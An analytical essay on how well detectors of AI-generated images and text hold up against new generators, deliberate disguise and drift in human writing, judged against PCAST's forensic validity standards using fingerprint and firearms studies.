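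In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired 126,600 images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026 with the same number of real pictures on similar subjects. They first ran 15 detectors as their developers had published them. Most scored around 50%, which is no better than guessing. One detector, AIDE, labelled almost everything real, so it recognised 99.3% of the real images but only 0.1% of the generated ones. A different threshold would not have made the detectors accurate, because they barely ranked generated images above real ones.

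Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 5% of the new collection and tested them on the rest. They also tried the retrained detectors on DailyBench, a separate 2026 collection that includes both fully generated and partly altered images. These are the results for four of them:

| Detector | Accuracy as published | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy on DailyBench after retraining | Real images flagged on DailyBench after retraining |
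|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND (2020) | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| AIDE (2025) | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 79.3% |
| SAFE (2025) | 50.0% | 57.9% | 51.1% | 62.2% |
| LTD (2026) | 50.0% | 87.1% | 51.9% | 90.1% |

Retraining greatly improved some detectors and hardly helped others. Even those that improved did so only on material similar to the new training set. After retraining, LTD flagged nine out of ten real images in DailyBench as fake. The real pictures in its training set all came from one large collection of web images, so it may have learned to classify real pictures from other sources as fake. A newsroom that retrained a detector this way because it missed nearly every fake could end up rejecting nearly every genuine photograph.

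JPEG compression, as well as new generators, may have caused the published versions to fail. Ding and colleagues saved every image again as a JPEG so that detectors could not rely on differences in file format, but this kind of compression can also erase the faint traces that detectors use. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 new deepfake images and found that JPEG compression could significantly reduce their accuracy. Even without that compression, fewer than half of the detectors had an AUROC above 0.6.

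*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) found milder effects when it compared five detectors trained on the same data. Their average AUROCs on images from 33 generators ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. On the 14 generators released after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, four of the detectors lost between 0.02 and 0.06, and the fifth did not get worse. So new image generators do not always make detectors fail, and the choice of training data seems to matter a great deal.

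### Images, video and sound in circulation

Most of these images came straight from a generator or an existing research collection, whereas pictures shared online have often been compressed, cropped or screenshotted. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on fakes that people circulated in 2024. The AUROCs of freely available detectors were on average 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on older laboratory collections. The best of these detectors reached an AUROC of only 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

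Retraining improved accuracy on the images only slightly. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that three free detectors reached between 61% and 69% accuracy after further training, while the best commercial one reached 82%. The collection contains 759 real images and 1,191 fakes, so if the test images had the same mix, a program that called every image fake would have been right 61% of the time. No commercial system in the test reached 90%, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

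These drops are large, but they don't show how much of the loss new generators caused, because the circulated fakes also differed from the laboratory ones in subject, file quality and other ways. A change of subject alone can sharply reduce a video detector's accuracy. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) tested eight video detectors and found that some scored above 0.9 on certain collections and close to chance on others. Detectors designed for faces did badly on general video, and those that did well on general video scored around 0.5 on faces. For audio, the 48% drop could reflect better voice cloning, noisier recordings or both.

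*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of time, because all of its images came from one platform. The researchers collected 10,866 images posted on X between 2023 and 2025 that users had identified as AI-generated in Community Notes, the platform's system for adding corrections to posts. For comparison, they collected the same number of real pictures posted with misleading captions. They labelled the images automatically, and a manual check of a sample confirmed about nine in ten of the labels.

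The researchers then ran six detection systems on the whole set without retraining any of them. Detection rates fell in every case.

| System | AI images caught, early 2023 | AI images caught, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised detector) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free (specialised detector) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 (general-purpose model) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general-purpose model) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

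False positive rates were high but roughly level over the same period. RINE flagged about 31% of the real pictures and B-Free about 28%. Some of the older images may have been in the general-purpose models' training data, which could have given the models an unfair advantage on those images and made their decline look steeper than it was. But that wouldn't explain the even larger drop for the specialised detectors.

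### Sudden breaks and steady decline

Detection could fail gradually as generators improve and each new model leaves fainter traces than the last. It could also fail suddenly, when a new model leaves different traces that are just as strong. Researchers can distinguish the two by retraining a detector on the new model's output, which should restore accuracy if the traces have only changed, but not if they have faded.

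Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors caught at least 97.4% of rewritten abstracts from each of 23 model versions, from GPT-4 in 2023 to the models of August 2026, when trained on the version being tested. Retraining raised detection from 26.6% to 100.0% for GPT-5 and from 3.8% to 97.4% for Muse-Glimmer. The earlier detectors failed on these models because they were out of date. The models' rewrites were still easy to distinguish from the original abstracts.

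The rewriting instructions also affected how detectable the text was. In a smaller experiment with about 400 training papers, detectors trained on the same model version that produced the rewrites caught a median of 97.3% of those written from key points. When the prompt asked only for improvements to an abstract's clarity and coherence, the median fell to 75.9%. Scientists who use AI to polish their own drafts may therefore be hard to catch even with an up-to-date detector.

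The images on X look much more like steady decline, but a series of sudden breaks could produce the same curve if people switch to new generators gradually. Suppose a detector catches 75% of images from old generators and only 15% of those from new ones. If the new generators' share of posts rises steadily from zero to 60% over three years, the overall detection rate will fall gradually from 75% to 39%, even though no generator has become harder to detect. *The Synthetic Media Shift* doesn't break its results down by generator or retrain the detectors, so either explanation could be right.

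Ding and colleagues did retrain their detectors, and the results suggest that retraining can partly restore accuracy. The best detector, which they designed, reached 88.5% accuracy, well below the figures for text. It was trained on only 12,660 images, so more data might close some of the gap. Its results also varied between generators in a way that a general fading of traces would not easily explain. Its average precision, a measure of how reliably it ranked generated images above real ones, was 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and 83.5% for ERNIE-Image.

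Even when retraining can restore a detector's accuracy after a new model is released, the loss of accuracy does harm in the meantime. The developer has to collect samples from the new model, retrain the detector, and check that it still works on older models, which is why Ren and colleagues have looked for ways to adapt a detector while it is in use. Until the retrained detector is ready, the existing one will still flag human authors at its usual rate but catch few of the new model's users, so a flag is weaker evidence than it was before the release.

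## Why a published detector is at a disadvantage

A new generator can get past a detector by accident. People can also get past one on purpose, and they have the advantage of acting after the developer has trained and released it. Until the next update, the detector gives the same text the same score, so anyone with access can check a text's score before handing it in.

### The cost of adapting

Computer scientists study this situation as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes one version, in which a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. A player called Contestant reads the rule and may then alter the application, which takes effort or money. Jury wants the rule to judge the original application correctly.

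Their example is a school that selects children by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates with doing well in class. Once parents learn of the rule, they can fill an attic with books that no one reads.

The school can still select the children it wants if books are expensive enough. In the model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a family will buy the books it needs to get in if they cost less than 2 in total. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 50 books, and each extra book costs 0.04. No family will then buy more than 49. If the school demands 100 books, a family with 51 will buy the rest and a family with 50 won't. The school gets the children it wanted, but many suitable families have to buy useless books. If books were free, every family could meet any threshold.

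The question for AI detection is therefore how hard it is to make AI text look human. Ren and colleagues note that models of strategic classification usually include a penalty for manipulation, so that it isn't unlimited. But a writer loses little by rewording an essay if the meaning survives.

Some writers seem to avoid a sign of AI once it becomes public. In March and April 2024, researchers named words such as "intricate" and "realm" as typical of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers on the preprint site arXiv and found that these words, and "delve", soon became less common. The use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which arouses less suspicion, kept rising. Newer models also use "delve" and "intricate" less, according to *Beyond Via* (2026), which may explain part of the fall. But the fall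 began before GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so Geng and Trotta think authors were avoiding the words.

Other writers don't adapt. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), researchers warned some writers that software would scan their work for AI. Those writers copied from a chatbot about as heavily as the ones who got no warning.

### Three tests of a fixed detector

In June 2026 Ren and colleagues measured how well fixed detectors work when someone disguises AI text, when a new generator appears and when human writing changes. They mainly used arXiv abstracts and AI versions of the same abstracts.

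Pangram caught 96.0% of ordinary AI versions but only 27.0% of versions written to avoid detection, with a verdict of "AI-assisted" counted as half a catch. Its overall scores imply that it flagged practically no human abstracts in either test, so the drop in accuracy came from missed AI text. Ren and colleagues also had a language model compare 100 abstracts with their disguised versions, and it found most of the content intact.

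Retraining helped only until evaders adapted to the retrained detector. Over three rounds, Ren and colleagues trained their own classifier on all the evasive text so far, then tested it on new text designed to evade that version. In the last round, it caught 49.2% of the new text. Evading the detector took more attempts in later rounds, but it was always possible.

Disguises that weren't aimed at a particular detector did less harm. Ren and colleagues' classifiers withstood most of a standard set of alterations on an older public collection. But Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* that simple changes of style could disrupt both trained classifiers and predictability methods.

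For the second test, Ren and colleagues gave Pangram 100 abstracts written by GPT-5.4 shortly after OpenAI released it on 5 March 2026. Pangram marked 34% as AI or AI-assisted. In the company's own test, reported the day after the release in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* (Masrour, 2026), Pangram flagged 1,135 of 1,141 GPT-5.4 texts without having been trained on any. Chance can't explain the gap, since the true rate for material like the 100 abstracts was probably between 25% and 44%. Ren and colleagues suggest that their texts differed in length, subject and prompt from those Pangram normally handles. Both figures can be correct for the texts tested, but neither is the detection rate for GPT-5.4 in general.

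The third test examined how often detectors mistake human writing for AI writing, an error that affects the writer. No one can be sure that a person wrote a given text after 2022, so Ren and colleagues pretended that chatbots had arrived in 2010. They trained detectors on human abstracts from that year and tested them on human abstracts up to 2020. One widely used method, which estimates the share of AI sentences in a collection, estimated 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, though the true share was close to zero. Their own classifier, which judges sentences one at a time, wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020.

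Scientific prose changed that much in a decade without chatbots, and chatbots may now be speeding up the change. In an experiment described in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When they later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23%. Such changes can also reverse. In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" rose to 44% above its expected level, then fell to 15% below.

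### Letting the detector move last

Ren and colleagues propose that the operator collect a batch of submissions, re-fit the detector to it, and only then give verdicts. The texts are not labelled as human or AI, but AI texts tend to resemble one another, even when people have disguised them. Ren and colleagues mention two professors who asked students to admit forbidden AI use and found "sincerely apologize" in an unusually large share of the replies, a pattern they could not have seen in a single reply.

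The operator also needs texts that people certainly wrote. Training then looks for the classifier that makes

Pr(classified as human, given that the text is from the batch)

as small as possible, while keeping

Pr(classified as human, given that the text is from the verified set) = 1

The first condition pushes the classifier to label the whole batch as AI. The second keeps it from labelling the batch's human texts that way, because they resemble the verified ones. The classifier therefore singles out the AI texts, even if disguised, provided they still differ from human writing. In practice, the program estimates what share of the batch is human, sets aside the most human-looking texts up to that share, trains on the rest as provisional examples of AI writing, and repeats.

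The re-fitted detector caught 93.3% of the kind of text that had got past Pangram. In the last of the three rounds it caught 99%, with a balanced accuracy of 94.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of human and AI text that a detector classifies correctly, so the re-fitted detector must also have flagged about 10% of human sentences. Pangram flagged almost no human text, and it was classifying whole abstracts rather than single sentences, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of re-fitting. The advantage also depended on the re-fitting itself, because new evasive text got past this detector too when Ren and colleagues held the batch fixed.

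In the main experiment, the researchers used 4,000 verified human abstracts and a batch built from 4,000 others and their AI versions, in which AI wrote 75% of the sentences. They then scored a separate set of texts from the same sources. Further tests showed that the batch needs only a fairly small amount of the new AI text, but that text has to be reasonably uniform. ArXiv, which received more than 24,000 papers in October 2024, might meet those conditions, but a teacher with 30 essays, three of them each written by a different AI tool, would not.

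Recent, verified human writing is harder to get. Ren and colleagues know of no solution except paying people to write, and paid writing isn't quite like other writing. They also warn that someone could submit misleading texts to spoil the re-fitting.

To account for drift in human writing, they swapped the roles and used known AI text as the fixed reference. The share of human sentences wrongly flagged then stayed at about 10% from 2010 to 2020, although this version was worse at catching AI text. For abstracts from 2023 and 2025, ordinary classifiers trained on 2020 writing estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as this version did. Pangram's estimate was close to the smaller one, which suggests that a large commercial training set has been enough to offset the drift so far.

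### Judging one person by what others submitted

Re-fitting a detector makes it harder to judge individuals, because the verdict on one student's essay then depends on what other students handed in. The same essay could pass in spring and fail in autumn because more of the autumn class used a chatbot whose style resembles the student's. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) points out that standard theory leaves out such effects because it assumes that one person's action doesn't affect others.

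The method also protects only people who write like those in the verified set. If native speakers wrote that whole set, but a tenth of the batch came from people writing in a second language, training would tend to push the second-language essays into the AI category, because the verified texts wouldn't account for them.

Appeals would also be difficult, because to reproduce the result a university would have to keep the whole batch, including the essays of students whom no one had accused. These objections matter much less when the aim is to estimate how much of a collection AI wrote. For texts of unknown origin, Ren and colleagues made only such estimates and labelled no individual paper.

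### Would secrecy work better?

A developer could instead stop outsiders from studying the detector. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) argues that the more accessible a detector is, the more easily people can evade it. A trained detector that anyone can download is the most exposed, followed by one that anyone can query without limit. A service restricted to approved users reveals less, and a detector that nobody outside the organisation knows about reveals the least. The paper suggests keeping the strongest detectors for the most serious cases, because each use of a detector may reveal something about how it works.

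Secrecy doesn't solve the other problems. In a competition Facebook ran in 2020, the program that did best on Facebook's own test videos got about 83% of them right, but its accuracy was about 57% on videos from real users, which nobody had made to fool it. Information can also leak, and Hardt and colleagues add that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. People will try to game a hidden classifier anyway, according to *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025).

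Leibowicz and colleagues also worry that restricting access would leave journalists in poorer countries without useful tools. When a detector is used to accuse people, secrecy prevents the accused and independent researchers from testing it. Disclosing part of how a detector works may be a workable compromise, since *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that revealing part of a rule can sometimes make decisions more accurate, by helping the people who deserve to pass more than those who don't.

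### Forgers and spammers

Most of the forensic disciplines that failed examined evidence such as hair and teeth, which doesn't change when a method is published, so their failures can't be blamed on an opponent who adapted. Art forgery is closer to AI-generated content because a forger can adapt to a known test. In the 1930s the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren hardened the paint on his fake Vermeers so that it would pass the solvent test experts used for old pictures. But he couldn't change the paintings once they had left his studio, and in the 1960s scientists showed that the paint was modern by measuring the radioactivity of the lead in it.

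An essay is also fixed once a student has handed it in, so a later detector may catch what an earlier one missed. But the experiment with 23 model versions showed that a newer version isn't always better on older text, and the university may have awarded the degree before the later detector is used.

Spam filtering is the best evidence that detection isn't futile, because email remains usable after decades of spammers adapting to filters. Early spam had subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which simple filters could catch. Spammers changed their wording and the filters changed in response, as *"In vivo" spam filtering* recounts. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) describes a never-ending arms race in which filters must keep adapting. *SpamDam* (2024) found that classifiers for spam text messages lost accuracy on later messages, and recommends continually retraining them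 on new ones.

Spam filters have advantages that AI detectors lack. People recognise spam when they read it and often report it, and *SpamDam* drew its data from such reports. The operator of an AI detector seldom learns who really wrote a text. Spammers also lose more by adapting, since a message meant to lure people to a malicious site is pointless without the link, as Hardt and colleagues observe. On real data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their classifier, which took such losses into account, beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, argue that opponents adapt to the particular classifier in use, so its designer has some control over what they do next.

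A platform that removes fake reviews or bot accounts is in much the same position as a spam filter, because its opponents have to get past it repeatedly, whereas a student needs to get only one essay past a detector.

Adaptation also changes who gets caught. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged 64% and 38% of research abstracts after light AI editing of a kind that guidelines allow. After a tool had disguised fully AI-written versions, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. The flags on the edited abstracts were right that AI had played a part, but an editor who treated every flag as misconduct would mostly punish people who had followed the rules and hidden nothing.

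### One version or a maintained service

Spam filtering has lasted as a service, although no single filter has. The same distinction applies to AI detectors. A frozen version, such as Pangram 3.2, is one program, and its measured error rates become less useful as the material it checks changes. A maintained service is the series of versions that a company offers under one name.

Pangram (2026) acknowledged in May that its detector had been classifying some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Version 3.3, released on 13 May, improved threefold on GPT-5.5 Pro and more than fourfold on Claude Opus 4.7, by the company's measurements. It also caught twice as much text from commercial tools that disguise AI text. When Ren and colleagues repeated their GPT-5.4 test later that month, Pangram did far better than in March.

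The improvement has continued. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested Pangram on passages from mathematical papers written before ChatGPT, which recent models had rewritten. From version 3.3.2 to version 4, Pangram's detection rate rose from 58.1% to 79.7% on ordinary prose and from 13.4% to 36.3% on proofs. Much of the remaining weakness on proofs came from its threshold. When Huang and colleagues reset the threshold to flag 0.1% of the human passages, version 4 caught 87.5% of the AI proofs. On the broader collection that Desai and colleagues used, version 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents with no false positives.

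But an error rate measured on one version may not apply to the next. Two days after releasing 3.3, Pangram changed how it divides documents of more than 450 words. Three days later, a bug fix altered up to 3% of its results. A student's essay checked on 12 May and again on 19 May would have gone through two different versions, with two more in between. Pangram promised no overall rise in false positives, but it noticed a slight increase for human writing that had gone through Google Translate.

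Developers can make such changes without notice, which is why the research group Epoch AI fixed the versions it used when it tested how well detectors catch imitations of an author's style. Pangram has promised to check each future release for lost accuracy. The relevant record for a maintained service includes those checks, how long customers waited for each update, and how much the detector missed in the meantime. Pangram's customers waited almost ten weeks between the release of GPT-5.4 and the release of version 3.3.

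## What it takes to show that a method works

Pangram's promise to check each release for lost accuracy is only as good as the checks. Forensic laboratories faced a similar problem, and PCAST set out in detail the two kinds of validity that a convincing check must establish. A method has foundational validity if tests have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if the person using it in a particular case used it and reported the result properly.

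A method is repeatable if the same examiner, given the same samples again, gets the same result, and reproducible if a different examiner also gets that result. It is accurate if examiners get the right answer both when two samples share a source and when they don't. A method doesn't have to be perfect in any of these ways, but tests must have shown how imperfect it is.

### The tests that PCAST asks for

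In DNA analysis of a single person's sample, nearly every step is done by machine or follows written rules, so scientists can measure the error in each one. PCAST calls such methods objective. Bullet comparison is subjective, because the examiner decides which scratches matter and how much agreement is enough, and no one can inspect those judgments. Testing it requires a black-box study, in which researchers give many examiners samples of known origin and count the wrong answers.

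PCAST sets conditions for these studies. The samples have to resemble real evidence, because an error rate measured on crisp fingerprints doesn't predict the rate for smudged ones. The examiners and anyone they deal with must not know the answers. The researchers have to settle the design and analysis in advance and let other scientists see the data. People with no stake in the outcome have to run or oversee the work, and separate groups have to reach similar results.

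The number of tests matters too. An examiner who makes no mistakes in ten tests hasn't shown that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

PCAST wants juries to hear the upper confidence limit on a method's error rate. If the method got every answer right in testing, this limit is the error rate at which it would have had a 5% chance of doing so. The limit is 26% after ten correct answers out of ten, and 3% after 100 out of 100.

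Once tests have measured a method's error rate, an examiner may not claim a lower one. If the method gives one false match in 50, the examiner has to say so and show that the samples in the study were relevant to the case. For firearms, PCAST also wants examiners to disclose their own scores on rigorous tests and whether they knew anything about the case that might have influenced them.

### Why experience is no substitute

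PCAST rejects the thousands of cases that examiners often cite as evidence that their methods work, because examiners seldom find out the right answer in casework and so can't count their past mistakes or learn from them. The FBI official who put the fingerprint error rate at one in 11 million had divided the one known mistake by the number of identifications, as if every mistake had come to light.

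PCAST says that certification, accreditation and codes of ethics don't show that a method works, since pseudoscientific fields have them too. Agreement among practitioners is also weak evidence, because bite-mark examiners defended bite-mark analysis. Even regular testing proves little if the tests are easy, and the president of the leading American supplier of these tests said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community".

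The professional standard in firearms analysis relies on the examiner's confidence. It allows an examiner to declare a match when the marks are in "sufficient agreement". By PCAST's account, marks agree sufficiently when the examiner is convinced that they are extremely unlikely to have come from different guns. A standard like this can't show how often convinced examiners are wrong.

### The FBI's fingerprint study

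The fingerprint study with six false matches is PCAST's model of a black-box study. For *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) assembled 744 pairs of prints. Each pair had one print like those left at crime scenes and one taken from a known person under controlled conditions. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger.

Each of the 169 examiners received about 100 pairs and had several weeks to judge them. For each pair, examiners first saw the crime-scene print and decided whether it was good enough to use. They saw the other print only after that decision, and they couldn't go back to earlier pairs. They could declare a match, rule one out or answer "inconclusive".

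Ulery and colleagues divided the six false matches by all 4,083 comparisons of usable prints from different fingers, which gives 0.15%. PCAST's figure of 0.17% is slightly higher because it leaves out the 455 inconclusive answers. Examiners missed true matches much more often. They wrongly ruled out 7.5% of true matches, and 85% of examiners made this error at least once.

Certification offered no visible protection against false matches. Of the five examiners who declared them, three were certified, one was not and one didn't say, about the same mix as among all participants. A second opinion might have helped more, because no two examiners made the same false match. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports a retest about seven months later. Examiners saw four of the falsely matched pairs again and repeated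 none of those errors, but they repeated 30% of their false exclusions.

PCAST's upper confidence limit of one in 306 is less reliable than it looks. The formula assumes that the comparisons were independent, but *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) points out that they weren't. The same examiners and the same pairs of prints recurred, and all the crime-scene prints came from 21 people. Most of the examiners were also volunteers, and all of them knew they were being tested.

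### Firearms studies and the closed set

Firearms examiners had published many studies in which they made almost no errors, but PCAST found that most of these studies made the task too easy. In a typical one, the examiner received bullets from ten guns and test-fired bullets from the same guns, and had to pair them up. An examiner could get everything right by matching each bullet to the closest candidate. In a real case, the gun that fired the bullet may not be among the candidates.

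Four such "closed-set" studies produced two false matches in about 10,200 conclusive answers, or one in 5,100. PCAST found only one properly designed study, which Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Iowa, completed in 2014. Its 218 examiners made 22 false matches in 1,443 conclusive comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, or one in 66, with an upper limit of one in 46. Five of the examiners made 20 of the errors. Because no second group had repeated the result, PCAST concluded that firearms analysis fell short of foundational validity.

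Ames Laboratory and the FBI then ran a larger test, reported in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021). The researchers sent bullets and cartridge cases to 173 volunteers, and chose guns and ammunition that would make the task hard. Each comparison set one unknown item against two from a known gun, and about a third of the comparisons were true matches. The estimated false positive rate was 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases.

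### What to do with "inconclusive"

Those low rates depend on how the researchers counted inconclusive answers. For bullets from different guns, the examiners declared 20 matches, ruled out 961 and called 1,861 inconclusive. For bullets from the same gun, they declared 1,076 matches, wrongly ruled out 41 and called 288 inconclusive.

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
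|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 41 of 1,405 (2.9%) |
| Left out | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 41 of 1,117 (3.7%) |
| Counted as errors | 1,881 of 2,842 (66.2%) | 329 of 1,405 (23.4%) |

The same test answers give a false positive rate of 0.7%, 2% or 66%, depending on how inconclusive answers are counted. According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), researchers almost always count them as correct, which gives the lowest figure.

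PCAST prefers to leave inconclusive answers out of the error rate, because a jury usually hears about a firm conclusion. In its example, a method gives 990 inconclusive answers and ten false matches in 1,000 tests. Calling this a 1% error rate would be misleading, since every firm answer was wrong. But leaving out inconclusive answers lets an examiner improve a score by avoiding hard cases. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, therefore recommend calculating the rate twice, as American regulators ask for medical tests, counting every inconclusive answer first as a non-match and then as a match. For the cartridge cases in the Ames and FBI study, this gives a false positive rate between 0.92% and 51.4%.

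Examiners reply that "inconclusive" is often the right answer, and a defence of the field in Scientific American calls inconclusive decisions "a feature, not a bug". Chumbley and colleagues explain that some bullets don't carry enough marks to support any conclusion, and that many laboratories don't let examiners rule out a gun without more information than the test provided.

The examiners are right that 66% is not the risk of a false match, since an inconclusive answer doesn't link anyone to a gun. But in this test, that answer came up in 65% of comparisons between different guns and only 20% of those involving the same gun. At those rates, an inconclusive result is some evidence that the suspect's gun did not fire the bullet, and a jury that takes it to mean "we can't tell" will miss that.

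Examiners may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. If they answer "inconclusive" in a test where they would have declared a match at work, the 0.7% figure is too low for real cases. Laboratories can address this by slipping disguised test items into ordinary casework. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that the Houston Forensic Science Center began doing this with its firearms analysts in 2015.

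Another approach is to ask where the inconclusive answers come from. They probably come from the bullets if nearly every examiner finds the same pair inconclusive, and from the examiners if they disagree about it. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) separates the two sources statistically, though how much difference this makes depends heavily on the study.

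### Too few guns

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 firearms studies and concluded that none could establish the field's validity. They objected to the inconclusive answers, the unrepresentative samples of guns and examiners, and the missing answers, which made up more than 30% of the data in the Ames and FBI study.

Cuellar and colleagues also found that the studies understated their uncertainty, because some guns are much harder to tell apart than others. When cartridge cases came from different guns, examiners correctly ruled out a match between 26% and 86% of the time, depending on which of 27 pistols of the same model the researchers had used. The published upper limit for the rate of false matches on cartridge cases was 1.57%, but after allowing for differences between guns, they calculated that the data could not rule out a rate of 18%.

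The 37 guns in that part of the study make only 18 pairs with no gun in common. If errors depended entirely on which two guns were compared, then by a rough calculation using PCAST's rule, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 15% even with no errors on those 18 pairs, however many examiners looked at each pair.

The 18% means that the study can't support a precise figure like 1%. It isn't an estimate of how often examiners are wrong, and a rate that high may be unlikely. Even a badly designed study can refute a claim of near-perfect accuracy, as this one does with 46 false matches across bullets and cartridge cases. Chin, Growns and colleagues observe in *Towards cumulative forensic science* that the critique could be read to mean that some of these flaws leave a study fit only for planning other studies, which would go too far. The study is much weaker evidence that errors are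 rare in casework, though its deliberately difficult specimens count in the examiners' favour.

### The objections to PCAST

In comments dated the day PCAST's report came out in September 2016, the FBI accused the council of making up its own criteria, not explaining how many studies are enough, and ignoring numerous published studies that seemed to meet those criteria.

The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents prosecutors, wrote to President Obama that PCAST had broken its own rule about independence. Eric Lander, who chaired PCAST's working group, sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which works to overturn wrongful convictions. The group also included no forensic scientists. The association argued that comparing marks is a technical skill, not measurement science, so PCAST should not have judged it by that standard. The Department of Justice later agreed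 that these methods are not measurement science. It also rejected the claims that a validation study must satisfy all the design conditions and that only black-box studies can supply error rates.

PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum, after inviting its critics to send any studies it had missed. Twenty-six parties responded and cited more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. The Justice Department told PCAST that it had no further studies. Many of the forensic organisations maintained that a subjective method could be valid without this kind of testing, but none named another way to show that a method was valid. Some compared themselves to doctors, who often act on experience. PCAST answered that doctors treat patients with their consent and for their benefit, whereas the law requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods.

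This answers the complaint about missing studies, but the charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss. PCAST accepted fingerprint analysis based on two studies, one run by FBI scientists and their collaborators and the other by a police department's own forensic bureau. It accepted the FBI study even though it admitted that the study lacked independent oversight. That weakens the case for fingerprint analysis a little, but it doesn't strengthen the case for bite-mark analysis.

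The Justice Department also has a point about black-box studies. PCAST's own best evidence against hair comparison, the 11% of matches that DNA contradicted, came from old case files. Case files can show that a method fails, but it is harder to use them to show that one works, because someone has to find the right answers by independent means, such as the DNA analysis used for hair.

### Applying the criteria to a detector

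PCAST would normally class a detector as an objective method, because it is a program. But a trained classifier is as opaque as an examiner's judgement, so it too has to be tested in a black-box study.

A developer needs about 30,000 human texts without a single false flag to bring the upper limit on a detector's false positive rate down to one in 10,000. A fingerprint examiner could never complete that many tests, but software can do so routinely. The texts have to come from many writers, though. If a detector tends to flag the same people, testing it on 30,000 essays by 300 students is closer to 300 tests than to 30,000, just as thousands of comparisons couldn't make up for having only 37 guns.

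A fixed version of a detector also gives the same result every time it checks the same text, even when that result is wrong. A second fingerprint examiner would probably have caught each of the six false matches, but running an essay through the same version again can't expose a false flag. A different detector might, but developers often train on similar material, so two detectors may well make the same mistake.

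Detector tests raise problems much like those disputed in firearms studies. When every AI text in a test comes from a generator that the detector trained on, the test resembles a closed set, and its detection rate is weak evidence of how well the detector will work on the next generator. Some detectors also give an answer similar to "inconclusive". Pangram can label a text "AI-assisted", which Nakajima and Mizuno counted as a detection and Ren and colleagues counted as half a detection. A detection rate is hard to interpret without the rule for counting such answers.

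### When the software changes

PCAST had already faced the question of which program a set of tests covers. Some crime-scene samples contain DNA from several people, and laboratories use software to estimate whether a suspect is one of them. In a murder case in upstate New York, two competing programs gave conflicting results on whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA, about 1% of the total. The judge excluded the software's results because no one had tested it enough.

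The developer of one program, Mark Perlin, told PCAST that testing was unnecessary, since his mathematical approach could not wrongly implicate anyone. PCAST disagreed because the mathematics relies on assumptions about DNA profiles that could be wrong. It found good evidence for such software only on mixtures of up to three people in which the suspect's share of the DNA was at least 20%. PCAST wants each program tested, and considers it valid only for the kinds of sample used in those tests.

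By the same reasoning, a detector would be valid only for certain languages, kinds of writing, text lengths and generators. It is less clear whether validating one version of a product such as Pangram also validates its other versions.

New fingerprint examiners replace those who retire, and no one repeats the FBI study each time. If fingerprint analysis can stay valid while its examiners change, one could reasonably argue that a detector might stay valid while its code changes, provided that the same company builds each version in the same way.

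But the FBI study tested 169 examiners, so it measured how much they differed from one another. Testing one version of a detector is like testing one examiner. To learn about the product, researchers would have to test many versions. Even if 20 in a row had acceptably low false positive rates, by the same formula up to 14% of versions could still have unacceptable ones. This also assumes that future versions will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when a developer rebuilds the detector to catch a new kind of generator. Foundational validity therefore applies only to the version tested, on the stated material. A good record across versions is a reason to expect the next one to work, but it can't replace a test, just as PCAST doesn't accept an examiner's long experience in place of one.

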